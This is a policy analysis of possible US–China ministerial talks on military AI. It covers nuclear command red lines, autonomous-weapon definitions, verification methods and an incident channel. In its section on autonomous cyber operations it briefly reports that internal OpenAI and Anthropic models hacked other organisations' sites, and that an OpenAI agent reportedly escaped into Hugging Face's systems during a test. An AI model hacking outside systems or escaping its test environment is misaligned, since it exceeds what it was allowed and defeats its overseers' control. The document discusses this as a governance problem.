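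Fear of sanctions best explains a further drop in Chinese hacking of American targets in the summer of 2015. FireEye suspected that Beijing might have arranged the drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. Segal and Laskai point out that Chinese hackers became more active in Southeast Asia that year, so they had not lost the ability to attack, and Beijing may have been holding them back from American targets for diplomatic reasons.

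Another possibility is that the hackers became harder to catch. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have planned all along to move the hacking from the army to more skilful operators in the Ministry of State Security. Theft would then have fallen while the new teams prepared, and later returned in a quieter form, which is roughly what happened. If they are right, an agency that had sent officials to the ministers' dialogue took over the theft. But the return also coincided with the trade war, when Beijing had less to gain from keeping its promise, so the timing alone doesn't show whether they are right.

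Most likely, public exposure and Xi's own reforms began the decline in theft, and the threat of sanctions then produced the pledge and some extra restraint. There is little evidence that the ministers' meetings reduced theft, but they may have helped preserve the restraint for a while by giving both governments a place to raise cases without another public quarrel.

### What outsiders could check, and what they couldn't

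Americans could judge whether China was keeping its pledge because the evidence was on American computers. A company whose designs were stolen could search its own network, hire investigators and give the results to the FBI. FireEye and CrowdStrike could compare hundreds of intrusions and publish the totals without access to Chinese government offices. Neither government controlled what they found, though they sometimes named the wrong culprit or missed a break-in.

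Military AI leaves much less evidence with the victim. After a missile strike, a ship's crew can work out from fragments what hit them and where it came from. But the fragments would be the same whether an officer spent an hour choosing the target or approved a program's suggestion in three seconds. The side that fired has the records that could show the difference, but it would be reluctant to hand them over because they would also show how its targeting system works.

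Part of the cyber pledge was also hard to verify. Investigators could see that hackers had copied a file, but they often couldn't prove that the purpose was commercial. A minister who suspected a breach of a promise on human control would have no evidence comparable to the copied file.

Washington could also punish cyber theft without punishing the whole country, because the Chinese companies that profited from stolen designs did business abroad and were vulnerable to Treasury sanctions. When an army lets software choose its targets, there is no obvious company to sanction. The United States could restrict China's access to chips, but it already does so for other reasons, and Beijing would have little cause to believe that a promise about human control would lift the restrictions.

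The guidelines from December 2015 would be easier to adapt. They specified what a request for help should contain and how soon the other side should answer, without requiring either government to admit fault. If a Chinese drone boat hit an American ship, the Pentagon could send a similar request asking who was responsible for the boat, whether it had been under remote control and whether others like it were still at sea, though it would still have to decide whether to believe the answers.

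## Which military AI red lines the sessions could discuss

The United States and China have never published a list of military AI limits they are willing to discuss. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that Beijing had not yet set out a clear agenda for its renewed AI dialogue with Washington. Ministers could still draw on the leaders' statements, older agreements and specialists' proposals, which suggest six possible red lines. The table lists them roughly by how close the two governments seem to accepting them.

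| Subject | Possible wording | Origin of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | Both sides will "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Lima statement, 2024 |
| AI elsewhere in NC3 | No AI system will be the only source of a warning of nuclear attack, and none will send or change a launch order | Illustrative draft |
| Interference with the other side's NC3 | Neither side will use AI to disable or deceive the other's nuclear warning and command systems | Illustrative draft |
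| Major military action | No major military operation will begin without a human "involved" | Bessent's account of Shenzhen, 2026 |
| Uncrewed craft at close range | Uncrewed ships and aircraft will keep clear of the other side's crewed ones and will not simulate attacks on them | Adapted from the US–Soviet rules of 1972 |
| Autonomous cyber operations | No AI agent will attack listed civilian systems, and a person will be able to stop any agent at any time | Illustrative draft, using Xiao's idea of "negative lists" |

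Ranking the red lines by how easily each side could check the other would give a very different order. A ship's crew can film a drone boat that comes too close, so rules for uncrewed craft would probably rank first and promises about nuclear command near the bottom.

### Nuclear weapons and the systems around them

In 2024, both governments agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Lyons wants that commitment to be written and verifiable, and CNAS wanted Trump to reaffirm it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, then taking it to the UN. Sun's essay appears in the university's collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

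The American position is less clear than it was in 2024. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded a Biden memorandum on AI in national security and its guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from removing humans from actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Trump's memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The rule may still exist in the classified annex Trump ordered, or in the separate policy the United States adopted for its nuclear forces in 2022. A Chinese minister could reasonably ask the Americans to restate the rule in public, and they would give up nothing by doing so if it still applies.

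Outsiders can't confirm whether a person or software makes the decision inside a command post. But neither government has an obvious reason to hand that decision to software, so weak verification matters less for this limit than for one that either side is tempted to break.

Limits on AI in the rest of NC3 would be harder to agree on. Sun considers a complete ban unrealistic and thinks both sides should also consider the benefits of using AI there. In the same collection's essay on military AI, Qi Haotian explains that AI enters these systems at many points, so the problem is much larger than who controls "the button". Sun suggests breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identifying the risk at each step, and then agreeing on red lines.

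For example, a satellite detects heat, software classifies it as a missile, officers assess the alarm, advisers prepare options, a leader decides, and crews receive the order. Software that classifies the satellite data may do little harm if officers compare its result with data from a separate radar. The danger is greater if the same program also interprets the radar data, because the same error could affect both results. This is the reason for a rule that AI should never be the only source of a warning.

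The 2022 US policy already seems to cover warning and advice, but China declined to sign the broad text in Seoul and might object to similar language here. Chinese specialists are still willing to discuss the subject. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed red lines in nuclear command among a few suitable topics, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Without describing their software, the two governments could tell each other which steps require a person to act, though neither could check the other's answer from outside.

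A promise not to interfere with the other side's NC3 has less support so far. Neither government is known to have proposed one for AI. Xiao probably comes closest by suggesting that the two countries identify categories of critical infrastructure to protect from AI-enabled cyber incidents, though she didn't mention nuclear command. The argument for a promise that covers NC3 is that the owner of a warning system may not be able to tell whether an intruder wants to spy on the system or blind it before an attack. If the intruder is an AI agent, it's also possible that its operators didn't choose the target.

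This promise is difficult because some satellites and communication networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and in a war each military would want to attack them to weaken the other's conventional forces. Neither government is likely to stop spying on the other's nuclear forces either. A ban that applied only to AI would be odd, because an officer typing commands could do the same damage. Ministers would do better to rule out any cyber operation that disables a nuclear warning system or makes it give false readings, whether a person or an AI carries it out. A country that found evidence of such an operation on its own network would hesitate to show it to the other side, because it could reveal how the network's defences work.

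Qi also worries that AI will make it easier to find hidden missiles. A country that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike might use them early. This is a serious concern, but it would be hard to turn into a red line because no nuclear power is likely to promise to stop looking for an enemy's missiles.

### How each country defines an autonomous weapon

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself. The directive allows the United States to build and use such weapons, but designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when troops use force. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't apply to cyber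 capabilities.

"Human judgment" is a looser standard than it may seem. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that it doesn't require manual control of the weapon, only broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. An officer who sends drones to hunt for radars in a particular valley may therefore have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody approves each radar as a target. Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as claiming that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each attack, which the directive doesn't require. The official may have been speaking loosely, but ministers would need to know which standard Washington was offering.

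The policy may also have changed. In NSPM-11, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. The deadline was 3 September 2026, but no update is known to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest version outsiders can read. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid revision could put American troops and allies at risk if it cut back testing or human judgment. He credited the existing directive with limiting where autonomous weapons can operate and ensuring that people can stop them.

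The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo in early December set deadlines for organising the command, two months after Hegseth proposed it.

China's best-known definition comes from a working paper it gave UN experts in 2022, which separates "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. China listed five features of an unacceptable weapon:

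- It can kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns by itself and goes beyond what people expected of it.

On the most natural reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, so Beijing could support a ban without giving up anything it was likely to build. The weapons China described as acceptable may be highly autonomous, but they remain under human control and a person can suspend them at any time.

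China's broader statements, such as its delegate's remarks at the REAIM summit, are stricter in tone. In September the foreign ministry said that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" and called the UN the main channel for governing it, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The ministry was answering a question about AI in general, so its answer is weak evidence of China's position on weapons. China is not known to have published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that instructs its own forces.

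Qi finds the American and Chinese positions compatible in spirit, and both could also permit the same weapons. Suppose a drone circles an area, picks out a radar and destroys it, though an operator could have recalled it. The Pentagon would call the drone autonomous and could approve it after a review, while China could call it acceptable because a person was able to stop it. If ministers promised only "human control", each side could keep the drone and claim to comply.

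The two policies do agree on one useful point, that a person should be able to stop the weapon. Ministers could probably settle that quite early. They would then have to decide what a drone should do when an enemy jams its radio link and nobody can recall it. Requiring it to return or land would restrict both armed forces, while letting it continue would allow the kind of weapon that both governments say they reject.

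Washington's partners have not settled on one phrase either. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that Australia's coalition partners use three different ones between them. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Ministers shouldn't wait for a definition that covers every system. They could choose five or six examples, such as the radar-hunting drone, and ask each side whether its rules allow them.

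### What the Shenzhen wording would cover

In the interview AsiaOne reported, Bessent applied the Shenzhen understanding first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions" and finally to the launch of a "major military operation". Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

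Suppose that, during a war, a program analyzes satellite pictures and radio signals and lists 80 missile launchers, radars and supply trucks as targets. An operator approves all 80 in ten minutes. That leaves 7.5 seconds per target, long enough to read a label, glance at a picture and press a button. If a proper check takes one minute, one operator would need 80 minutes to check every target, and finishing in ten minutes would take eight operators.

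A human was "involved" 80 times in the ordinary sense of the word. That would still be true if the software did not show the operator how uncertain its assessment of a target was, or if the operator could approve with one click but had to write an explanation for every refusal. Bessent's wording requires a person to take part, but not that the person have enough information, time or authority to say no.

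Whether the action was "major" is also hard to say. The people under attack would think so, but an army could treat the strikes as 80 small actions, or argue that the only major decision was the general's order that morning to begin the campaign. The number of targets is a poor guide, because one strike on a radar that warns China of nuclear attack could be more dangerous than 80 strikes on trucks.

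The wording could also cause the opposite problem by prohibiting automated missile defence, which both countries want to keep. A missile that appears 30 kilometres from a ship and travels at one kilometre a second will arrive in 30 seconds. At 7.5 seconds per decision, an operator could approve shots at only four such missiles. A crew facing a larger attack would have to let the system fire automatically. Taken literally, Bessent's first version would forbid this unless switching the system on counts as involvement. But if it does count, the rule would also allow an army to switch on a swarm of attack drones and leave them to choose their own targets.

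The table applies Bessent's three versions to these cases.

| Case | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | Launch of a "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves 80 targets in ten minutes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ship's defences fire automatically at incoming missiles | Forbidden, unless switching them on counts | Allowed, unless defence against a large attack is "major" | Allowed |
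| Drone finds and destroys one radar without approval | Forbidden, unless sending the drone counts | Depends on the radar | Allowed if a person ordered the operation |

Neither country's published policy would forbid the ship's defences. Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review for human-supervised systems that protect a crewed ship or base by shooting at incoming weapons. China's 2022 paper would allow them as long as a person could suspend them. An interceptor that destroys a rocket shortly after launch would be harder to classify. Its operators might have only a few minutes to fire, so they would be tempted to automate the decision, but a mistake could destroy a rocket carrying a satellite over the other side's territory.

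A version that ministers could review might read:

> Each side will ensure that a named officer authorises every attack in which AI selects or recommends targets. The officer will approve either each target or a stated type of target within a stated area and period. The officer will have enough information and time to refuse, and will be able to stop the attack. Automatic defences that an officer has switched on and can switch off may fire at weapons that are about to strike. Each side will keep records of these decisions and explain its procedures to the other every year.

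In the example, the army would have to choose between two honest descriptions of what happened. It could say that the operator approved 80 separate targets and explain how 7.5 seconds was enough for each. Or it could say that an officer had authorised two hours of attacks on missile launchers and radars in a certain area, in which case the supply trucks should not have been on the list.

This version omits the word "major", so it covers more than Bessent said the presidents had agreed, and both armed forces might resist it. A narrower text could keep the word and list what it covers, such as attacks on the other side's home territory, satellites or nuclear forces. That would be easier to accept but would exclude most of the fighting in which AI is likely to choose targets.

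"Time to refuse" is also vague. A fixed minimum, such as 30 seconds per target, would be simple to review, but an army could comply just by making the operator wait before pressing the button. Ministers might learn more by asking how often operators refuse. If an army's operators never rejected a target in a year of exercises, either its software is nearly perfect or they aren't really checking its choices.

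### Uncrewed craft and cyber operations

Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft may deserve higher priority than they usually get. CNAS suggested that new technology might require changes to rules of engagement. The two militaries could add such changes to the non-binding rules for encounters that they already review every year. Neither has publicly said whether it would accept special rules for uncrewed craft.

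A rule on how close drone boats may come to crewed warships wouldn't have to mention AI. If both sides agreed on a minimum distance of 500 metres, radar could show that a boat had come within 200 metres, whether a program or a distant operator was steering it. The rule could also set out how the warship's captain should contact the person responsible for the boat. The main obstacle would be the dispute over American surveillance near China's coast.

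Autonomous cyber operations are probably the hardest of the six subjects. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Xiao writes that during a test an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. If an American military agent accidentally got into a Chinese power company's network in the same way, Beijing would see an attack on its grid, possibly before anyone in Washington knew about the intrusion.

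Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, wants the two governments to define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, according to Brookings. Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. She proposes them as a way to prevent misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups, so also applying them to armed forces would greatly extend her idea.

Neither government has publicly offered to limit its own military hackers in this way. Before the September talks, Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested asking AI companies to "police themselves", according to a Reuters report quoted by the Center for American Progress. Self-policing by companies would not limit operations by the armed forces. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, said talks on AI rules would require Washington to distinguish real security threats from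 technological competition and to show first that any rules were equally effective against its own companies.

The victim of a cyber intrusion can often find traces of the intruder, but these may not show whether a person or an AI agent chose the target. A promise to be able to stop an agent is therefore easier to test than a promise that people will choose the targets. If Beijing called Washington about an intrusion, Chinese engineers could see whether the activity stopped soon afterwards. Washington would not have to admit fault, just as the Soviets admitted none when the suspicious use of the SA-5 radar stopped.

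### Checking a promise about software

Software is hard to verify because the version an inspector sees today may not be the one that runs tomorrow. Suppose a Chinese officer shows American visitors a control station where a drone can't fire until somebody clicks "approve". A technician could change that setting after they leave, and the drone would look the same. The visitors could ask for a copy of the code and check again later, but American engineers could then study the copy for ways to fool the targeting program. Even full access to the code wouldn't show whether the person clicking "approve" normally has 7.5 seconds or an hour.

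Governments are secretive about autonomous weapons even with their own citizens. After the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023, its officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the directive's senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A Chinese delegation would be unlikely to learn more than American reporters did.

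Several partial checks are available, but all would reveal carelessness more readily than deliberate deception. The simplest is to publish doctrine. Officers train on written rules, and a government that changes them has to tell many people, so a secret reversal is difficult but not impossible. The yearly review that Trump ordered for Directive 3000.09 would give American cabinet secretaries a regular occasion to explain what had changed. China would first have to publish something comparable.

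The two sides could also compare how they test weapons. Qi thinks they might eventually share limited information about testing practices and safety. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment sensibly suggests that, for commercial models, the two countries could discuss how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal how they get models to disclose sensitive data. For a targeting system, each side could say how many trials it runs, whether they include jamming and bad weather, and who can reject the system, while keeping the results secret. NSPM-11 gave American officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, for publication where appropriate, so Washington may already have methods it could share.

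Exercises would test the people as well as the software. Xiao has suggested joint or parallel exercises on AI-related risks. In a parallel version, each side could give its own operators a list of 80 targets with eight deliberate mistakes, such as a hospital labelled as a command post. The operators would work at their normal speed, and officials would compare how many mistakes they caught. A government could lie about its score, but if its operators caught only one of the eight, it would still learn before a war that its own procedures can miss most such mistakes.

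After an accident, investigators would need records. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a US Senate committee has approved rules that would require autonomous weapons to record "target selection data and logic" and let people intervene. If a US drone damaged a Chinese ship, Washington could release the few minutes of records covering the collision.

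If Washington released its records after an accident, Beijing would naturally suspect that somebody had edited them. A standard cryptographic technique could help. Each side would regularly run its records through a formula that produces a short code, or "fingerprint", and give only the code to the other. Changing even one character in the records would produce a different code. After an accident, the other side could recalculate the code from the released records and see whether it matched. A match would prove that nobody had altered the records since handing over the code, but not that they were complete or accurate in the first place.

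Qi's proposal for an emergency channel would fit this kind of review because its purpose is narrow. Officials would use the channel to establish whether a dangerous AI malfunction was real, whether it was spreading, and whether somebody had faked it, but not to settle the crisis or decide who was to blame. Their messages would follow a template giving the time of the event, what it had affected, how confident they were about its source, any signs of deception, and what they had done to contain it.

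### Whether ministers should discuss limits yet

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander would put off discussing red lines until regular exchanges between experts have restored some trust. In their Brookings article, they advise the two governments not to seek even shared norms yet. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each government adopts safety measures it considers useful, whatever the other does. Singer would also begin with testing, though he is more optimistic than they are about what the two sides could discuss now.

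Other specialists want to discuss limits sooner. Triolo's list includes cyber operations and "autonomous military escalation". CNAS calls military AI "the most tractable issue" in the wider AI agenda because both countries want to avoid an unintended war, whereas mutual distrust complicates talks about AI misuse. It wanted Trump and Xi to refresh existing American principles and tell their armed forces to work out the details. Sun wants red lines for NC3 but also warns against "rushing into substantive military dialogues", so his position is closer to MacCarthy and Schonander's than it first appears.

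These writers disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. MacCarthy and Schonander are mainly concerned with general AI models, where experts can learn from each other's tests without giving away military secrets. They make a good case for starting there. The same approach would work less well for weapons, because engineers on both sides would have to withhold most of what they knew. Years of such exchanges might give ministers very little they could use.

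The presidents have also moved ahead of this sequence. Biden and Xi accepted a limit in Lima and, if Bessent is right, Trump and Xi accepted another in Shenzhen. Experts would have a clearer task if ministers asked them to explain what "human control" and "major military action" mean than if the experts met to exchange general best practices. This wouldn't require a new concession from either side. For cyber operations, where neither government has offered to limit its own forces, the more cautious approach is probably right.

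Waiting will make limits harder to agree on, because armed forces will resist limits on systems they have already bought and trained with. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion, or 240 times as much, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. CSIS also notes that officials still tend to think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, although the software that commands many of them may soon make the important choices. If ministers begin with a rule about drones, they may have to write another for that software within a few years.

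### Keeping chips and access to models off the agenda

Writers who disagree about red lines mostly agree that ministers should not bargain over export controls in the same talks. Singer rejects any exchange of "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease its controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety measures. He says the Chinese experts who came to Geneva in 2024 wanted the controls lifted, while the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks. Chris McGuire favours tighter controls but also wants to keep them out of a dialogue on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander say that separating the two issues allows members of Congress who want a hard line on chips to support the talks.

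Access to American models raises a similar problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials. Chinese institutions might have used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. But Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander would leave it off the agenda for that reason. The Center for American Progress has a broader agenda than either, including possible ways to slow development of the most advanced AI. It too warns against spending the whole meeting on export controls and claims that Chinese companies copy American models.

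Chinese specialists have a fair objection to this arrangement. Xiao argues that new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round make technical cooperation harder, even if nobody discusses them at the meeting. Cai wants reciprocity and says China would not accept risk-assessment rules that Washington wrote alone. The separation is particularly awkward for military AI because Washington justifies its chip controls partly by what China's armed forces could do with the chips. A Chinese minister might ask why Beijing should limit its targeting software while the United States tries to deny China the chips.

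Linking a red line to chip export controls would make the red line less reliable. If Beijing promised human control of nuclear weapons in return for chips, it could threaten to withdraw the promise whenever Washington tightened those export controls, as the Commerce Department did three days before the Shenzhen summit.

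## Who should attend and how the sessions should be run

Few officials in Washington or Beijing can both explain how an AI system fails and make commitments about its use. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". The people who know how to test advanced models have little power, and decision-makers have hardly any staff who can do the testing. A session on any of the six red lines would need technical experts and decision-makers from each country, and at least one person on each side who can answer for the armed forces.

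### Who knows and who decides

The US government's best testers of commercial models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others let it examine their models, but it can only make recommendations. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations temporarily. Bessent has the president's trust, which CAISI lacks, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little experience with AI.

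In China, the Cyberspace Administration under Zhuang Rongwen clears AI services before their release, and He Lifeng negotiates with Washington. Neither has a specialised body for evaluating the most dangerous models. Some of the best testing is done at institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, led by Zhou Bowen. The laboratory belongs to a network of institutes set up in 2025, but the network is an awkward counterpart for CAISI because no member can make commitments for the others. The foreign ministry can negotiate, but Asia Society judges that it lacks the rank to direct the regulators, the economic planners or the army.

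Asia Society was writing about commercial models, and the gap is different for weapons. Armed forces test their own systems and decide how to use them, so they have both the expertise and much of the authority. But neither country's military is known to have sent anyone to the AI talks. The Pentagon's under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in the reviews of autonomous weapons that Directive 3000.09 requires. They probably know far more than anyone at the Treasury about which American weapons choose their own targets. China's Central Military Commission has a Science and Technology Commission, with local teams that look for commercial inventions the forces could use.

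### Matching ranks

Protocol normally pairs ministers with ministers, which works badly here because the US and Chinese defence ministers have different powers. The US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, comes directly below the president in the chain of command. China's defence minister, Dong Jun, deals mainly with foreign militaries. He does not command China's forces and has no seat on the Central Military Commission, the body that commands them. Hegseth could accept a rule for drone boats during a meeting, while Dong would have to take it home for approval.

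Several purges have left the commission nearly empty. China removed Generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from it on 28 August 2026, leaving two active members of the original seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The Party expelled both men on 21 September, as China Military's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports. The only member left besides Xi is General Zhang Shengmin, a vice chairman who joined the Politburo on 29 October. He also helps run the body that investigates misconduct in the forces, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). He has the rank to speak for the military, but his disciplinary work is poor preparation for discussing targeting software.

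Vice chairmen of the commission seldom meet American officials in any case. Kerry met one in 2015, and Sullivan met another, Zhang Youxia, who has since been expelled, in August 2024. The Chinese general at the 2017 Diplomatic and Security Dialogue was chief of the Joint Staff Department, the post Liu has just lost. Many other senior posts appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders this summer, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). An officer unsure of his job will be very reluctant to say anything new to Americans.

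Washington would do better to ask what a Chinese delegate is authorized to discuss than what rank he holds. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, so he could give a mid-ranking general written permission to discuss two or three listed subjects. Ranks also did not match in the US–Soviet Standing Consultative Commission, but each delegation had both civilian and military expertise to draw on.

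### Which ministers should lead

Four pairs of officials could plausibly lead the sessions.

| Leads | What they could deliver | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury secretary and vice premier | Access to both presidents, regular meetings, an incident channel for commercial models | Any authority over weapons, and distance from the tariff dispute |
| Secretary of state and foreign minister | Agreed wording, arms control specialists, contact with other nuclear powers | Knowledge of how forces operate and, in China, influence over the army |
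| Secretary of war and defence minister | Rules for uncrewed craft, exercises, answers about accidents | In China, the power to agree without the Central Military Commission |
| National security adviser and China's senior diplomat | Private bargaining and pressure on departments that object | A department to carry out the result |

Another pair, Michael Kratsios of the White House science office and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, has the right technical background but no role in defence. Domino Theory reports that Kratsios said he met Yin at a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill shortly before the September talks. They could usefully compare how companies test models.

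In July there was also a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, who runs Xi's office. Writing for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander worried that this would make the talks more political, and advised Washington to send equally senior officials together with real experts. Asia Society is more interested in Cai, because he is close to Xi and sits on the commissions that supervise national security and the internet. Cai would probably be more useful for getting Xi to approve a mandate than for a two-day discussion of how to define a swarm.

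For limits on weapons, the foreign and defence ministers should probably lead together. The nearest precedent is the Diplomatic and Security Dialogue of 2017 and 2018, where each side paired a senior diplomat with a defence or military chief. The State Department has a bureau for arms control, deterrence and stability, which Asia Society calls the natural home for that side of an AI dialogue. Its Chinese counterpart already covers military AI. Li Chijiang, who led China's delegation to the February summit in Spain, is a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, according to Geopolitechs. Bessent and He could keep the commercial talks. A new group would have to get the working relationship and mandate that they already have, so the first step might have to be smaller, such as adding one officer from each side to the existing dialogue.

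### The AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

The most developed design for a standing body comes from Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Godek and Elmgren proposed it in September 2026 as the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, or AIRID, and gave it four functions:

- It would develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
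- The two governments would use it to exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and their own domestic rules.
- It would set up procedures for notifying the other side of an incident.
- After an incident, officials would consult each other and review what had happened.

A coordinating group would run the dialogue, supported by several subgroups, each with its own lead agencies. The basic format comes from the annual US–China naval safety talks, the MMCA. Each government would appoint a representative to head its side, as the presidents did for the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. The subgroups would include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists from both military and civilian fields. Existing defence channels, including the MMCA and the telephone link, would continue to handle collisions and other physical accidents involving military AI. The two governments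 would introduce these arrangements in phases.

Godek and Elmgren chose the MMCA because it shows that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The MMCA has indeed outlasted several crises, but it has done much less to change how crews behave. A dialogue that copies its format could have the same weakness, because none of the four functions is to agree a limit. AIRID would suit the work between ministers' sessions very well, but ministers would still have to negotiate the red lines themselves.

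The division between cyber and physical accidents might also cause trouble. If somebody hacked an American drone boat and it headed for a Chinese frigate, Beijing would not know whether to call the cyber subgroup, which would understand the cause, or the naval officers, who would understand the danger. A single duty office would have to take the first message and pass it on.

For military AI, a sensible order would be to appoint contacts and agree on a few definitions, then begin notification, and start joint reviews only after both sides have gone through at least one exercise. Reviews are the most demanding step because each government has to explain a failure to a rival.

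### From the leaders' mandate to the next summit

A session would begin with a written instruction from the two presidents, which should name the subjects, the leads and the date by which the leads must report. Trump's mixed views make this more important than usual. In May he told Fox News it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails while the two countries were competing, though he also wanted some, according to the interview reproduced in Geopolitechs. Without a written instruction, an American cabinet secretary could not be sure which of these views the president would act on.

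About a month before the ministers met, the two sides would exchange papers answering the same question, such as who must approve an attack when software has picked the target. Both sides should send their papers at the same hour so that neither can adjust its answer to the other's. Xiao Qian complains in her essay for Tsinghua CISS that Beijing's silence about its own aims has let the United States shape many of the proposed agenda items. The two sides could take turns choosing the questions, so that Beijing would have to choose some.

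Experts would then turn the answers into a draft and mark every disagreement in it. One side might want "a named officer" to authorise an attack and the other "a human operator". The experts would explain in a sentence what depends on the choice, in this case that a named officer can be held to account later, while "a human operator" could mean anyone at the console. The ministers would then choose a phrase, send it back with better instructions, or refer it to the presidents.

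Before leaving, the heads of delegation should sign a private record, in English and Chinese, of what they had agreed, what they had not, and which questions each side had promised to answer. The last two items matter because different officials may attend the next session. The public readouts could stay separate, as both governments prefer, if they shared one identically worded paragraph. Trump and Xi did not do this in Shenzhen, so people have to rely on a television interview instead.

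The last step is a short report to the next summit. Two pages would be enough to list what the ministers had settled and which decisions only the presidents could make.

### What the incident channel needs

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on Monday 21 September that Bessent had proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan the day before, and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. On Friday 25 September, the White House listed the system as agreed. Five days is quick for diplomacy, which helps to explain why the result is one sentence long. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by EconoTimes, points out that the two countries have no shared criteria for sending a notice or shared understanding of how to respond to one, so either could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

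Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* offers a starting definition of an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or falls into the wrong hands, endangering life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and clearly hostile acts by a state.

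This threshold seems right for a commercial model that is attacking power companies in several countries. It's too high for armed forces. A drone boat that ignores its operator, passes 100 metres from a destroyer and then stops has hurt nobody, but the destroyer's captain and his superiors will badly want to know why. A document on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, separates the continuous sharing of information from the reporting of a particular incident and from the joint work of containing one. Elmgren and Koh use the same distinction for their own three tiers. For military AI, the tiers might work like this (the time limits are illustrations):

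- Staff send routine messages every month, such as a test or notice of a large drone exercise.
- They report within 24 hours if an AI-enabled system has done something near the other side's forces that its operators did not order, even if it caused no harm.
- They send an alert at once if such a system is out of control and threatens the other side's forces, satellites or networks.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department host the American end of the channel with help from CAISI. The department already runs the nuclear risk reduction centre, where the director is a diplomat and the deputy is a serving officer, traditionally from the air force. In their version for AI, the deputy would come from CAISI. China's foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration would staff the other end. A channel that also covered weapons should keep the military deputy, because a CAISI engineer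 can explain why a model failed but can't find out which unit launched a boat. Someone who reads both languages would have to be on duty at all times.

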